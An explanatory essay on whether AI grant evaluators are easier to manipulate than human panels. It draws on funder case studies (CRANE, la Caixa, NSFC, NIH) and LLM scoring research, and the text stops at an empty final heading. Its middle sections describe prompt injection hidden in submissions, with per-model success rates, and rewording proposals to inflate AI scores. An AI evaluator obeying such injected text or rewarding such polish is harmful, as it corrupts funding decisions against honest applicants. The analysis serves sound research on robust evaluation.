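# Are AI allocators easier to manipulate than human committees?

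## What counts as manipulating someone who hands out money or permits?

Researchers apply for grants, firms bid for public contracts, and drug makers ask regulators for licences. An allocator is the person, committee or AI system that decides whether to grant the money, contract or permit. Most allocators rely on evaluators, who score or rank the applications and may or may not make the final decision. Evaluators have traditionally been people, but some funders now also use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read an application and write a score with reasons. Some applicants try to change the result by means other than a better application. Whether AI evaluators are easier to influence in this way than human committees depends first on what counts as manipulation.

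### One application, two routes

An engineer asks the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, to pay for three years of work on batteries. According to *After submission*, a University of Leeds guide for applicants, funders' staff usually begin by checking that a proposal fits the scheme, and they use its keywords and classifications to choose expert reviewers, who then score it. If most of the reviews are unsupportive, EPSRC rejects the proposal without letting the engineer reply, as its *What happens after you submit your proposal* explains. Otherwise the engineer sees the comments and may correct factual mistakes and answer questions. A panel then uses the reviews and the reply to rank the proposal against its competitors, but panel members are not allowed to review the proposal afresh. *How we make decisions*, from EPSRC's parent body, UK Research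 and Innovation (UKRI), describes the last step. Applications usually fall into three tiers. The top tier has priority, the bottom tier gets nothing, and the funder may draw lots or choose strategically within the middle tier, as far as the budget allows.

An interested party can influence this process at several points besides the proposal. The engineer chooses the keywords, which help determine who reviews the proposal, and has another chance to persuade in the reply. Reviewers and panel members have friends, rivals and favourite fields that could sway their judgement. Even before the engineer applied, anyone with access to the funder could have lobbied over the wording of the call and its criteria.

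In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues had several LLMs score 2,267 real 2023 applications to EPSRC and its social-science counterpart. They turned the funder's published criteria into instructions, converted the applications to plain text where necessary, and gave the LLMs the two sections on the project's vision and approach. Their best-performing model, Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times under slightly different wordings, and they averaged the results.

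An applicant to an AI allocator can manipulate the document and also exploit its conversion to text, because the text that software extracts from a file can differ from what a person sees on the page. The model's instructions also affect scores. On one social-science call, Gemma 3 27B gave an average score of 4.82 under long instructions and 4.41 under short ones, a difference similar in size to the standard deviation between applications (0.29 to 0.47). A shift that affects every application equally doesn't change the ranking, but it could decide who gets through if there is a fixed pass mark. Lobbyists can't form a personal relationship with the model, but they can with the people who choose it, train it and write its instructions.

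### A definition that fits people and machines

Philosophers have mostly defined manipulation by its effect on the target's mind, and they usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of force. None of them fits every clear case. Most people would call nagging manipulative even though it hides nothing, and it seems odd to apply the word to dressing up for an interview, which gives the interviewer hardly any reason to hire. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a philosophical book on the subject, raises the suspicion that no definition will ever work. Committees add a further difficulty, and *On the concept of political manipulation* treats the manipulation of committees,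 institutions and states separately from that of individuals. Applying any account based on bypassing reason to an LLM requires first deciding whether the LLM reasons.

Computer scientists avoid this problem by looking at the thing being judged rather than the judge's mind. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) consider a person with features x who faces a scoring rule f. The person picks the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), the score after the change minus the cost of making it. The change may also affect the person's true quality, Y. The person has improved if Y rises along with the score, and has gamed the rule if the score rises but Y stays the same.

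Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens job candidates partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule rewards improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, a candidate can raise their score by contributing more without becoming more skilled. The candidate does the same thing and gets the same score in both cases, and the only difference is whether contributing causes skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind.

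Manipulation means changing a decision without changing the merit of what is being judged. Gaming is manipulation through the scoring rule, where the applicant learns what the rule rewards and supplies it. Bribing a reviewer is manipulation but not gaming. In the model of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), a change can raise both the score and the probability that the applicant really qualifies, and which changes count as manipulation depends on the rule in force. The same edit could therefore be gaming at one funder and improvement at another.

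Nobody knows the true merit of a research proposal. Thelwall and colleagues note that experts disagree sharply and that there is no gold standard. Experimenters can still test for manipulation by holding the substance fixed and changing only the presentation. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), they reword only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of its text, and leave the experiments and conclusions alone, so a higher score from an AI reviewer cannot reflect better science. It is much harder to vary a ten-year friendship between an applicant and a panel member while holding everything else fixed, which is one reason the evidence on human evaluators looks so different from the evidence on AI.

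### The consultant, and some things that are not manipulation

Read literally, the definition counts clearer writing as manipulation, because clearer writing may well change the decision without changing the project's merit. The natural fix is to exempt persuasion that works by showing the evaluator something true that bears on merit.

Paid help with proposals can involve improvement, persuasion or manipulation. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress*, a critique of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), mentions an email advertising a programme that taught applicants to "successfully write for reviewers", and a website that advised them to engage the reviewer's "reptilian brain". Suppose a consultant works on the battery proposal. If the consultant notices that the experiment has too few test cells and the engineer adds more, the consultant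 has improved the proposal. Moving the main idea from page six to page one is persuasion, since it helps reviewers judge the project more accurately. Changing "may" to "will" throughout is manipulation, though it is hard to imagine a funder punishing it. As a rough test, if polish would help a weak proposal as much as a strong one, it carries no information about merit.

AI has made this sort of polish almost effortless. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which an author has an AI system rewrite a paper once, with no hidden text and no tuning against the reviewer. The rewrite raises AI reviewers' scores and breaks no current conference policy, so a funder cannot measure how much manipulation it faces by counting broken rules. Some gaming is also defensible, such as when an applicant words a sound proposal to get it past a badly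 built filter. Miller and colleagues note that the label "gaming" usually reflects the viewpoint of whoever runs the system.

A reviewer who misreads a method and marks it down has not been manipulated, because nobody set out to cause the mistake. EPSRC's right of reply exists partly to catch such errors.

Grant reviewers also often disagree without anyone manipulating them. In the British data, the scores of two reviewers of the same proposal correlated at only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, report that correlations at major funders often fall between 0.2 and 0.4. They add that much of the variation is systematic, because reviewers weigh originality, feasibility and track record differently. Many decisions therefore depend on which reviewers a proposal happens to get, even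 when no one cheats. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) explain in *Designing Scientific Grants* that more weak applicants find it worthwhile to apply when scores follow merit less closely, but these applicants aren't manipulating anyone by taking that chance.

A funding system can be biased for years without anyone exploiting it. In *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020) analysed 38,250 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation. After adjustment for field, age and other factors, men's applications scored 0.08 points higher than women's on a six-point scale, and reviewers based outside Switzerland gave scores 0.47 points higher than Swiss ones. Applicants caused neither gap. But they can exploit a bias if they can influence who reviews them, and the foundation let them suggest their own reviewers. Those reviewers gave scores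 0.49 points higher than other reviewers did, after adjustment, even though the foundation screened out recent co-authors and colleagues from the same institution. Part of that gap may be innocent, since applicants might nominate the people who understand their work best. The study had no independent measure of quality, but the foundation ended the practice anyway.

### Four targets

An interested party can target the document, the evaluator's interests and relationships, the rules and criteria, or the choice of evaluator.

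| Target | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The document | An applicant overstates what a pilot study found | An applicant rewords an abstract until the AI's score rises |
| The evaluator's interests and relationships | An applicant quietly contacts a panel member | A company that trains the model tilts it towards its own partners |
| The rules and criteria | A bidder lobbies for a specification that only its product meets | An insider rewrites the scoring instructions |
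| The choice of evaluator | An applicant nominates a friendly reviewer | A supplier steers an agency towards a lenient model |

Funders police relationships between applicants and evaluators more openly than other kinds of manipulation. NIH tells applicants not to contact the reviewers or council members who are evaluating their application, and it can refer offenders for suspension or debarment across the US government. In the formula above, these penalties raise c, the cost of manipulation, which includes money, time and the risk of punishment. Even without contact from applicants, panel members have a reason to inflate scores in their own field, because high scores can bring the field more money, as Carnehl and colleagues point out.

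A lasting tilt towards an industry is called capture. Under the standard definition, from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School, capture occurs when an industry's own intent and action repeatedly move regulation, in law or in practice, away from the public interest and towards that industry. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the definition in full. Without the requirement of intent, any regulator that happened to agree with an industry would look captured. The public interest is hard to define, so Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purpose of the statutes that a legislature has passed. He also treats capture as a spectrum from weak to strong. Moss and Carpenter reject the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators.

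Capture, extended here to grant panels and AI systems, means a decision-maker's lasting bias towards an interest it is supposed to judge. A manipulator who fools a panel once must fool it again for the next application, whereas a captured evaluator keeps favouring the same interest. An LLM has no career to advance and no old friends, so its bias would have to come from its training, its instructions or its owners. Thelwall and colleagues raise the possibility that commercial models bring their creators' political priorities into funding decisions on sensitive topics.

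The choice of evaluator deserves more attention than it gets, because whoever picks the model can make the scoring more lenient or harsher. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve LLMs review 898 papers from two AI conferences. Llama-3.3-70B scored the papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference and year. GPT-5.4 scored about half a point lower than the humans in two of the three sets. Some funders prevent interested parties from making this choice when the reviewers are people. *Applicants as reviewers* evaluates a scheme in which an algorithm assigns the reviewers and avoids matches within the same institution.

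### Accuracy and resistance to manipulation

An evaluator's accuracy is an average over the applications that ordinarily arrive, while its resistance to manipulation depends on how far someone with given resources can move its decision by designing an application to win. An evaluator that errs on one document in a thousand is 99.9% accurate. But if an applicant can work out what kind of document it gets wrong and write one, the attempt will succeed almost every time, and the evaluator's accuracy on last year's applications doesn't measure this risk.

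The usual way to train a classifier is to pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on past examples. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Zhang and Conitzer that this method fails when people game the rule, even in settings that would otherwise be easy. The past examples come from people who were not yet responding to the rule.

The British study has the same gap. Its applicants were writing in 2023 for human readers, so their proposals cannot show how the results would hold up once applicants knew that a model was scoring them. Gemma 3 27B's averaged scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Thelwall and colleagues translate their results into a 57% to 61% chance of picking the proposal that the reviewers preferred from a pair, compared with 50% by chance. The model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, close to the 0.24 between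 reviewers.

Li and colleagues tested the same models for similarity to human reviewers and for resistance to manipulation. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were among the closest to human reviewers in the topics they raised. The researchers then tried prompt injection, placing text in a submitted document that an AI evaluator reads as an instruction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised their scores for 7% to 13% of the papers they had first scored below 8 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for 74% to 79%. Raising similar topics is a weak stand-in for accuracy, and prompt injection is only one kind of attack. Still, a funder choosing among the three by their similarity to human reviewers would not have learned of this difference. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research, lists robustness to manipulation as a separate requirement for a useful AI review.

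The abstract of *Fair or Flawed?* (Sikimić, 2025) calls for AI grant review to be accurate and transparent, with human reviewers free to override the AI, but it does not mention resistance to manipulation. Those demands are sensible, but publishing a scoring guide for transparency also shows applicants what to write towards.

An allocator can also resist manipulation without being able to find merit. In a properly run lottery, for example, no wording in a proposal can change the odds. Carnehl and colleagues describe a more sophisticated design from economic theory. Applicants with similar prospects each report their own merit. If nobody claims merit above a set threshold, the funder draws lots. Otherwise it investigates the highest claim in depth and pays only if the claim proves true. Applicants then gain nothing by exaggerating, and the funder normally has to read at most one application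 closely. The design depends on the in-depth check always revealing the truth, but a friendly reviewer or a hidden instruction would corrupt that same check.

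## Where do AI systems already help decide who gets funded?

Most research funders still forbid AI to screen applications on scientific merit, according to *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) by DORA, a campaign to reform how research is assessed. The pressure to relax that rule comes from the growing number of applications. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022. A few funders already let AI make part of the decision, and in 2026 one British network gave it a larger role than applicants would accept.

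### CRANE

The Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE) is an academic network led by the University of Oxford with £6 million from EPSRC, according to Greenberg's *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. In June 2026 it opened a call for pilot projects, which closed on 31 July. Suggested topics included preventing the manipulation of AI systems that support human decisions. CRANE had about £580,000 to give, enough for at least eleven projects of up to £50,000 each.

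In the call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking. It did not name the tools or warn that AI alone could reject a proposal. It also promised that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, so an applicant could reasonably have expected a person to read the proposal. The call's web page, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, did not mention AI in assessment.

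On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any human read them. This was triage, a first screening that removes some applications before full review. Academics objected, and by 5 October CRANE had promised to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

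Critics objected to the lack of human reviewers, but the filter also created an incentive for manipulation. If the number of awards is fixed, removing half the applicants doubles the average chance of those who remain, so the applicants, who were cybersecurity researchers, had a lot to gain from getting past it.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has used AI triage for longer, with people checking every rejection. Its health programme funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €500,000 for one institution and €1 million for a consortium. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and has typically funded about one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who work for the foundation and its suppliers, describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

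The foundation trained three language models on the full texts of past proposals and reviewers' scores for them, which ranged from 1 to 8. The models learned to sort proposals into a bottom, middle and top class. For the 2023 round, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54. The system flags a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest.

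These models, which Thelwall and colleagues describe as LLMs, are an older and smaller kind that sorts text into classes and cannot write reasons. They also don't follow instructions, so prompt injection doesn't work on them. Applicants might still manipulate them by rewording proposals to resemble past winners, because the models pick up statistical similarities to past proposals.

The foundation first ran the system in 2022 alongside its normal process, without acting on the results, and began using it in 2023. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the figures for the 2025 round.

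| Round | Applications | Flagged by the AI | Reinstated by people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (not acted on) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2025 the remaining 638 applications went to specialist reviewers, and 34 won funding. Passing the triage therefore raised an application's average chance of funding only from 4.8% to 5.3%, a far smaller gain than CRANE's applicants got from passing its filter.

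The 2022 trial is the most informative round, because every flagged proposal also went through normal review. Only one of the 116 won funding, whereas a random 116 would have included five or six winners, so the models were evidently finding weak proposals. The human checkers did less well. They reinstated 30 proposals, none of which reached the interview stage, and both checkers confirmed the rejection of the one that went on to win. They also rejected a second eventual winner, which the models had not flagged and the foundation had mixed in with the others. In 2023, one of the 35 reinstated proposals reached an interview, but none won funding.

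Both misjudged winners looked unlike the projects that usually succeed in the programme. The checkers worried that knowing a proposal was already marked for removal would sway them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that people in this position have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. They said their main concern was that rejected applicants still had no way to appeal in 2024.

They also write that someone could game the system with a nonsensical proposal that the models don't flag, but peer review would then reject it, so the only harm would be some wasted reviewing. That argument is convincing for nonsense, but less so for a dull but plausible proposal reworded to resemble past winners, which might do well with lenient reviewers. The foundation's checkers would normally never see such a proposal, because they look at what the models flag.

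CRANE could not easily have copied this system, because the foundation needed years of scored proposals in a stable format and CRANE was running the main call of its first phase. The foundation had too few scored proposals to extend the method to its own innovation programme.

### Trials and administrative uses

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, has tested AI for shortlisting while people still review every proposal. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year, and generalist reviewers cut them to about 15 before subject experts get involved. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a group of AI agents that each prepare part of an analysis, such as a literature review. A final agent then compares two proposals at a time and picks the stronger one. After more than a thousand comparisons, the system ranks the proposals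 using the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players.

The staff ran this system on more than 200 applications from four years of past decisions. It identified the projects that eventually won funding as well as the generalist reviewers did. Ranking a whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

A proposal had to get through the generalists' shortlist to win, so the outcome partly reflects their own choices, which biases this comparison in their favor. But if the agents could search online for literature, they may have come across traces of projects that had already won, which would bias it in favor of the AI. Stanford Impact Labs mentions no safeguard against this. In the 2025–26 cycle, it went beyond the backtest and showed AI reports to key decision-makers before they settled the shortlist. The reports informed some of the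 marginal choices.

UKRI has been more cautious than the network it helped to fund. In September 2026, it announced eight changes to grant assessment as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. It will test letting its own staff reject applications before review, and make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. For AI, it will begin with a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that the new science minister introduced the changes by calling funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", so the political pressure is for faster assessment.

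A retrospective trial is a sensible first step because nobody loses a grant if the AI does badly, but no test on old applications can measure resistance to manipulation. UKRI's Metascience Unit is also paying for a wider set of experiments. According to The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, a team will test LLMs as a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer, a summarizer of other reviews, and specialists that each score one criterion.

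Many more funders use AI for administration, mainly to match applications to reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list national funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that had automated systems for this by 2024, and *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, includes a Swiss example. These systems choose the people who judge merit rather than judging it themselves. The Russian Science Foundation adopted its system partly so that panel chairs would no longer choose reviewers. Applicants could still pick keywords to influence which reviewers they get, but a panel chair could no longer help a friend by choosing sympathetic ones.

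### Rules against delegation

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, has the strictest rules on reviewers' use of AI. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026), prohibit reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to an outside service such as ChatGPT, because proposals are confidential. Reviewers also may not delegate the evaluation, even to a model that runs on their own computer and shares no data.

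The second principle bars reviewers from asking an AI system to summarize a proposal as a substitute for reading it, judge its novelty, draft a review for later editing, or even check whether a finished review has missed something important. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or look up the topic. If all reviewers comply, there is no AI evaluator to act on a hidden instruction in an ERC proposal. But the ERC would struggle to detect a reviewer who broke the rule by using a private model on a laptop.

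Other funders have banned AI from peer review, mainly because of concerns about confidentiality and reliability. By 2024, NIH and the Australian Research Council had barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give factual errors, breaches of confidentiality and bias as the reasons. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* describes a joint statement, signed by eight funders in Britain including UKRI, that peer reviewers should not use AI in their assessments.

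These rules all bind individual reviewers. They don't obviously stop a funder from running a model itself, under its own security and with its own instructions. If the only worry is confidentiality, UKRI can consistently tell reviewers not to use AI while it tests AI assessment in-house. But the ERC's objection to delegation would also apply to a secure system that the funder owned.

### How accurate are the scores?

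The best evidence on current grant applications comes from Thelwall and colleagues' study of 2,267 British proposals. They compared the LLMs with the reviewers who first scored each proposal and with the panellists who scored the remaining proposals before meeting.

| Average correlation | With individual reviewers | With individual panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Best LLM (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
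| Another human in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model falls much further short of the panellists than of the reviewers. Part of that gap has little to do with judgement, because panellists saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would push them towards agreement, and the model had neither. The gap also varied by call. In one engineering call, the panellists' scores correlated with each other at 0.51 and with the model's at 0.18, while in one social-science call the figures were 0.23 and 0.08.

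The model's correlation of 0.19 is low partly because the human reviewers disagree so much with each other. If each reviewer's score combines a judgement that all reviewers share with an independent error, and two reviewers correlate at 0.24, then each correlates with the shared judgement at the square root of 0.24, or about 0.5. Even a perfect judge would therefore correlate with a single reviewer at only about 0.5. On the same assumption, the model correlates with the shared judgement at about 0.4. By this measure, the model is a somewhat worse reviewer than a typical human, but it costs much less.

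That may be good enough for some jobs but not others. Suppose a filter rejects the bottom half of applications, as CRANE's did, using scores that correlate with the reviewers' average at 0.26, as Gemma's did. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the filter would reject nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in their top tenth. A random cut would reject half of them, and a single human reviewer would reject about a quarter. CRANE may have used a better model and lost fewer. The "la Caixa" filter is safer partly because it removes far fewer proposals.

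The LLMs' scores were also closer together than the human reviewers'. In the first engineering call, Gemma's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.29 points on the six-point scale, compared with 0.82 for the reviewers. Funders can correct for this by using ranks, but when scores are this close, a small change in score moves a proposal further in the ranking. If wording alone could add 0.3 points, it would lift an average proposal above roughly 84% of the field in Gemma's ranking, compared with about 64% in the reviewers' ranking.

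These results probably understate what AI can do in late 2026. UKRI required models that could run offline in a secure environment, so Thelwall and colleagues tested six small and medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download. They chose Gemma in 2025, and it was well behind the strongest commercial systems. The models also weren't given each application's budget or the team's record. But more text does not always help. When Sandström and Thelwall tried the same model on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when given only titles and summaries, and at 0.24 when given the full proposals. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, a funder might get its most accurate scores from titles and summaries, which are the easiest parts of an application to rewrite.

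Thelwall and colleagues conclude that LLMs are too weak to replace the final panel. They suggest using LLMs to pick out the weakest proposals, to stand in for one reviewer, or perhaps to decide alone on grants too small to justify experts' time. CRANE's grants of £10,000 to £50,000 are arguably that small, but its applicants still objected.

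## How are human grant panels gamed?

Applicants may gain an advantage with a human grant panel by knowing one of its members, telephoning a likely reviewer, arranging for an ally to review the proposal, or writing the kind of proposal that reviewers like to fund. Economists have measured fairly well how much knowing a panel member helps. Much of the evidence on the other methods comes from surveys and disciplinary cases, which show that people try them but rarely show how often they work.

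### Friends on the panel

In 1995, 114 people applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Five reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4, and the council released the scores only after a court ruled that they were public documents. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) used the scores to compare applicants with similar publication records. Applicants affiliated with a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex and productivity. An unaffiliated applicant would have needed 67 more "impact points" to make up the difference. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 3 earns three of these points, and the average applicant had 40 in total. Men had a similar advantage over women, 0.21 points.

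The council already barred reviewers from scoring anyone they were affiliated with, so the bonus came entirely from the other committee members. Wennerås and Wold think these members were favouring their colleagues' associates. The members might also have known something about those applicants that a publication count misses. A regression on 114 people can't rule that out, especially as only about one in eight had a tie. Sandström and Hällsten (2008) repeated this observational analysis on 280 Swedish medical applications from 2004. Women no longer scored lower, but a tie to a reviewer still added about 15% to the score.

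These applicants may not have manipulated anyone, but the size of the bonus indicates how much an applicant could gain by asking a friend for a favour.

*Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) had a better design. It studied elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering from 2001 to 2013. These bodies award membership rather than grants, but each member is associated with an extra $9.5 million a year in government funding for their institution. The study checked whether each candidate shared a home city with a member of the standing committee that runs elections in the candidate's department. Hometown ties matter a great deal in China's culture of exchanging favours.

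| Share of candidates | Hometown tie to the committee | No such tie |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage, by post | 38.8% | 40.6% |
| Won election after passing it | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Won election overall | 19.6% | 13.7% |

After adjustment for city, university, employer and other factors, a hometown tie made election 39% more likely. Ties to ordinary members of the department or to other departments' committees didn't help, as they should have if some cities simply produced better chemists. Among those elected, candidates with ties were about half as likely to have a paper with more than 100 citations. Hometowns weren't assigned at random, but this is fairly strong evidence that the ties themselves changed the results. *Gender-specific favoritism in science* (Bao and Huang, 2024), a later study of the same academies, found that some ties helped men more than women.

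The whole hometown advantage arose at the second stage, where members meet and vote in person. Publication records predicted who survived the postal stage but not who won at the meeting. In 2007, under outside pressure, the academies raised the share of votes a candidate needed from half to two thirds and began publishing the names of nominees and winners online. The advantage then virtually disappeared. Because both changes came at once, we can't tell which one worked, though Fisman and colleagues suspect it was the voting rule.

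They also describe a senior engineer at the railway ministry who took about $7.5 million in bribes and spent nearly half of it trying to buy membership, although he had never published a peer-reviewed article. He fell one vote short in 2009, two years after the reform.

The largest study of ties between grant applicants and panellists concerns the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC). Three to five reviewers first assess each proposal by post, and a panel of 13 to 20 people then decides among the 30% or so that pass. In *Connections and Scientific Grants*, Hu and Huang (2022) identified about 9,000 panellists and the researchers who had previously shared an NSFC grant with them. These researchers won more than twice as many grants in years when their contact sat on a panel. The effect was much smaller in other years, and it almost vanished when the contact's panel covered a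 different field or type of grant. After winning, connected researchers published 9% fewer first-authored papers than unconnected winners.

The comparison across years is persuasive because a researcher's talent doesn't change when a colleague joins a panel. But the effect is puzzlingly large. Panels approve about three quarters of the proposals that reach them, and at least 62% in every category for which Hu and Huang give figures. Even a panellist who could guarantee approval would therefore raise an average applicant's chances by 60% at most. For the chances to double, panellists would also have to influence the earlier postal reviews, or connected researchers would have to apply more often in years when a colleague is on the panel. Hu and Huang think they can rule out more frequent applications. Influence over the postal reviews is also hard to explain, because NSFC picks the reviewers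 at random and names panellists only days before they meet.

Evidence from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) complicates the case for keeping friends and close colleagues off an applicant's review committee. NIH applicants usually know who most of the committee's permanent members are, and they usually get the committee they ask for. Danielle Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committee members who reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would not separate favouritism from merit. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have similar scientific qualifications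 to temporary ones but more influence.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. That is far less than the Chinese effects, though citing someone is a much weaker tie than having shared a grant. Li then tested whether related reviewers were also better judges. She measured the quality of rejected applications through the papers the same scientists published soon afterwards, since NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished. Funding decisions followed quality more closely when a related permanent member was present, so reviewers were better at judging work close to their own as well as biased towards it.

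The benefit of closely linked reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed the harm of their bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding these reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. The published version of the study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm of bias. Li measures quality by publications and citations, which well-connected scientists can to some extent supply to one another, so the true balance could be less favourable. Funders also have to look beyond the average, because applicants who start seeking out committees full of people who cite them would increase the bias without adding expertise.

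Reviewers who work close to a proposal's topic aren't always more generous. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment on the distance between a proposal's subject and the evaluator's expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites data from a blinded experiment of this kind, in which reviewers closer to the topic scored more harshly. This finding and Li's could both be right if reviewers know the flaws of their own field best and go easy only on people they recognise. Hiding names would then remove much of the bias and keep the expertise. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is correct.

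### Approaching reviewers directly

Chinese researchers call it "saying hello" when an applicant or someone acting for them contacts a reviewer through personal connections. South China Morning Post's *Goodbye to science funding bias in China?* (2023) reports that over 70% of the NSFC reviewers surveyed in 2021 had been approached during a review. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *国家自然科学基金项目评审的评价研究*, found far lower rates in 70,275 reviewer responses to surveys that NSFC commissioned from 2015 to 2019. About 10% reported an approach during postal review, and about 13% during panel review in the two years when the survey covered it.

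Lobbying is unlikely to have grown sevenfold in two years, though it may have become more common. The surveys may have measured different things. If one reviewer in ten is approached each year, at random, about 70% will have been approached at least once after eleven or twelve years. Reviewers may also under-report, since accepting such a request is misconduct. Neither survey measured how often lobbying worked.

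Reviewers' names are supposed to be secret, but an applicant in a small field can guess who the likely reviewers are and contact several of them. Names can also leak. In the surveys that Liu and colleagues analysed, 10% of reviewers said that when they received an application on an unfamiliar topic, their first choice was to ask a better-informed colleague to help review it. This breaks NSFC's rules and reveals to the colleague who is reviewing the application. Jia reported an older case for SciDev.Net in which an NSFC reviewer's name got out after he had turned down friends. The online system needed two passwords, but his colleagues suggested that the people who ran it could still leak names.

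In 2023 NSFC, working with the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency, banned two dozen kinds of solicitation, housed applicants and panellists in separate hotels, and made panellists hand their phones to hotel staff. Panellists were to learn who the applicants were only when they entered the meeting room. These rules make lobbying harder during the meeting but do less to prevent it a month earlier.

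Those caught face heavy penalties. NSFC's *国家自然科学基金委案件通报* (2026), a notice of misconduct cases, describes a Shanghai academic who lobbied potential reviewers on other people's behalf between 2021 and 2024. NSFC barred him from applying and from reviewing for five years. But punishment is slow. Caixin Global's *Five Chinese Scientists Stripped of Awards for Corruption and Misconduct* (2025) describes a researcher who in 2021 lobbied several potential reviewers for her own grant and, as a reviewer herself, leaked voting results. NSFC did not cancel her active grants until October 2024.

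Punishment also seems rare. The joint campaign had received 58 complaints by August 2023. DORA's *National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC)* puts the number of outside reviewers at 70,000, so if 10% of them are approached in a year, about 7,000 could complain. The 58 complaints cover only part of a year, and the campaign may already have deterred some lobbyists. Even so, an applicant considering a phone call to a reviewer would probably put the chance of punishment at around 1% or less. NSFC's call for 2025 applications, *关于2025年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2025), still described lobbying as a stubborn disease and promised a special campaign against it.

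NSFC has since turned to anonymous review, with two rounds for general grants and the most widely used youth grants, according to Academic Jobs' *NSFC Review Reform 2026*. The reform is too new to have results. The academies' experience gives some reason for optimism, since hometown ties had no effect at the postal stage. However, reviewers at that stage could see the candidates' names, and they had no meeting at which someone could pressure them.

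### Rings, invented reviewers and a leak

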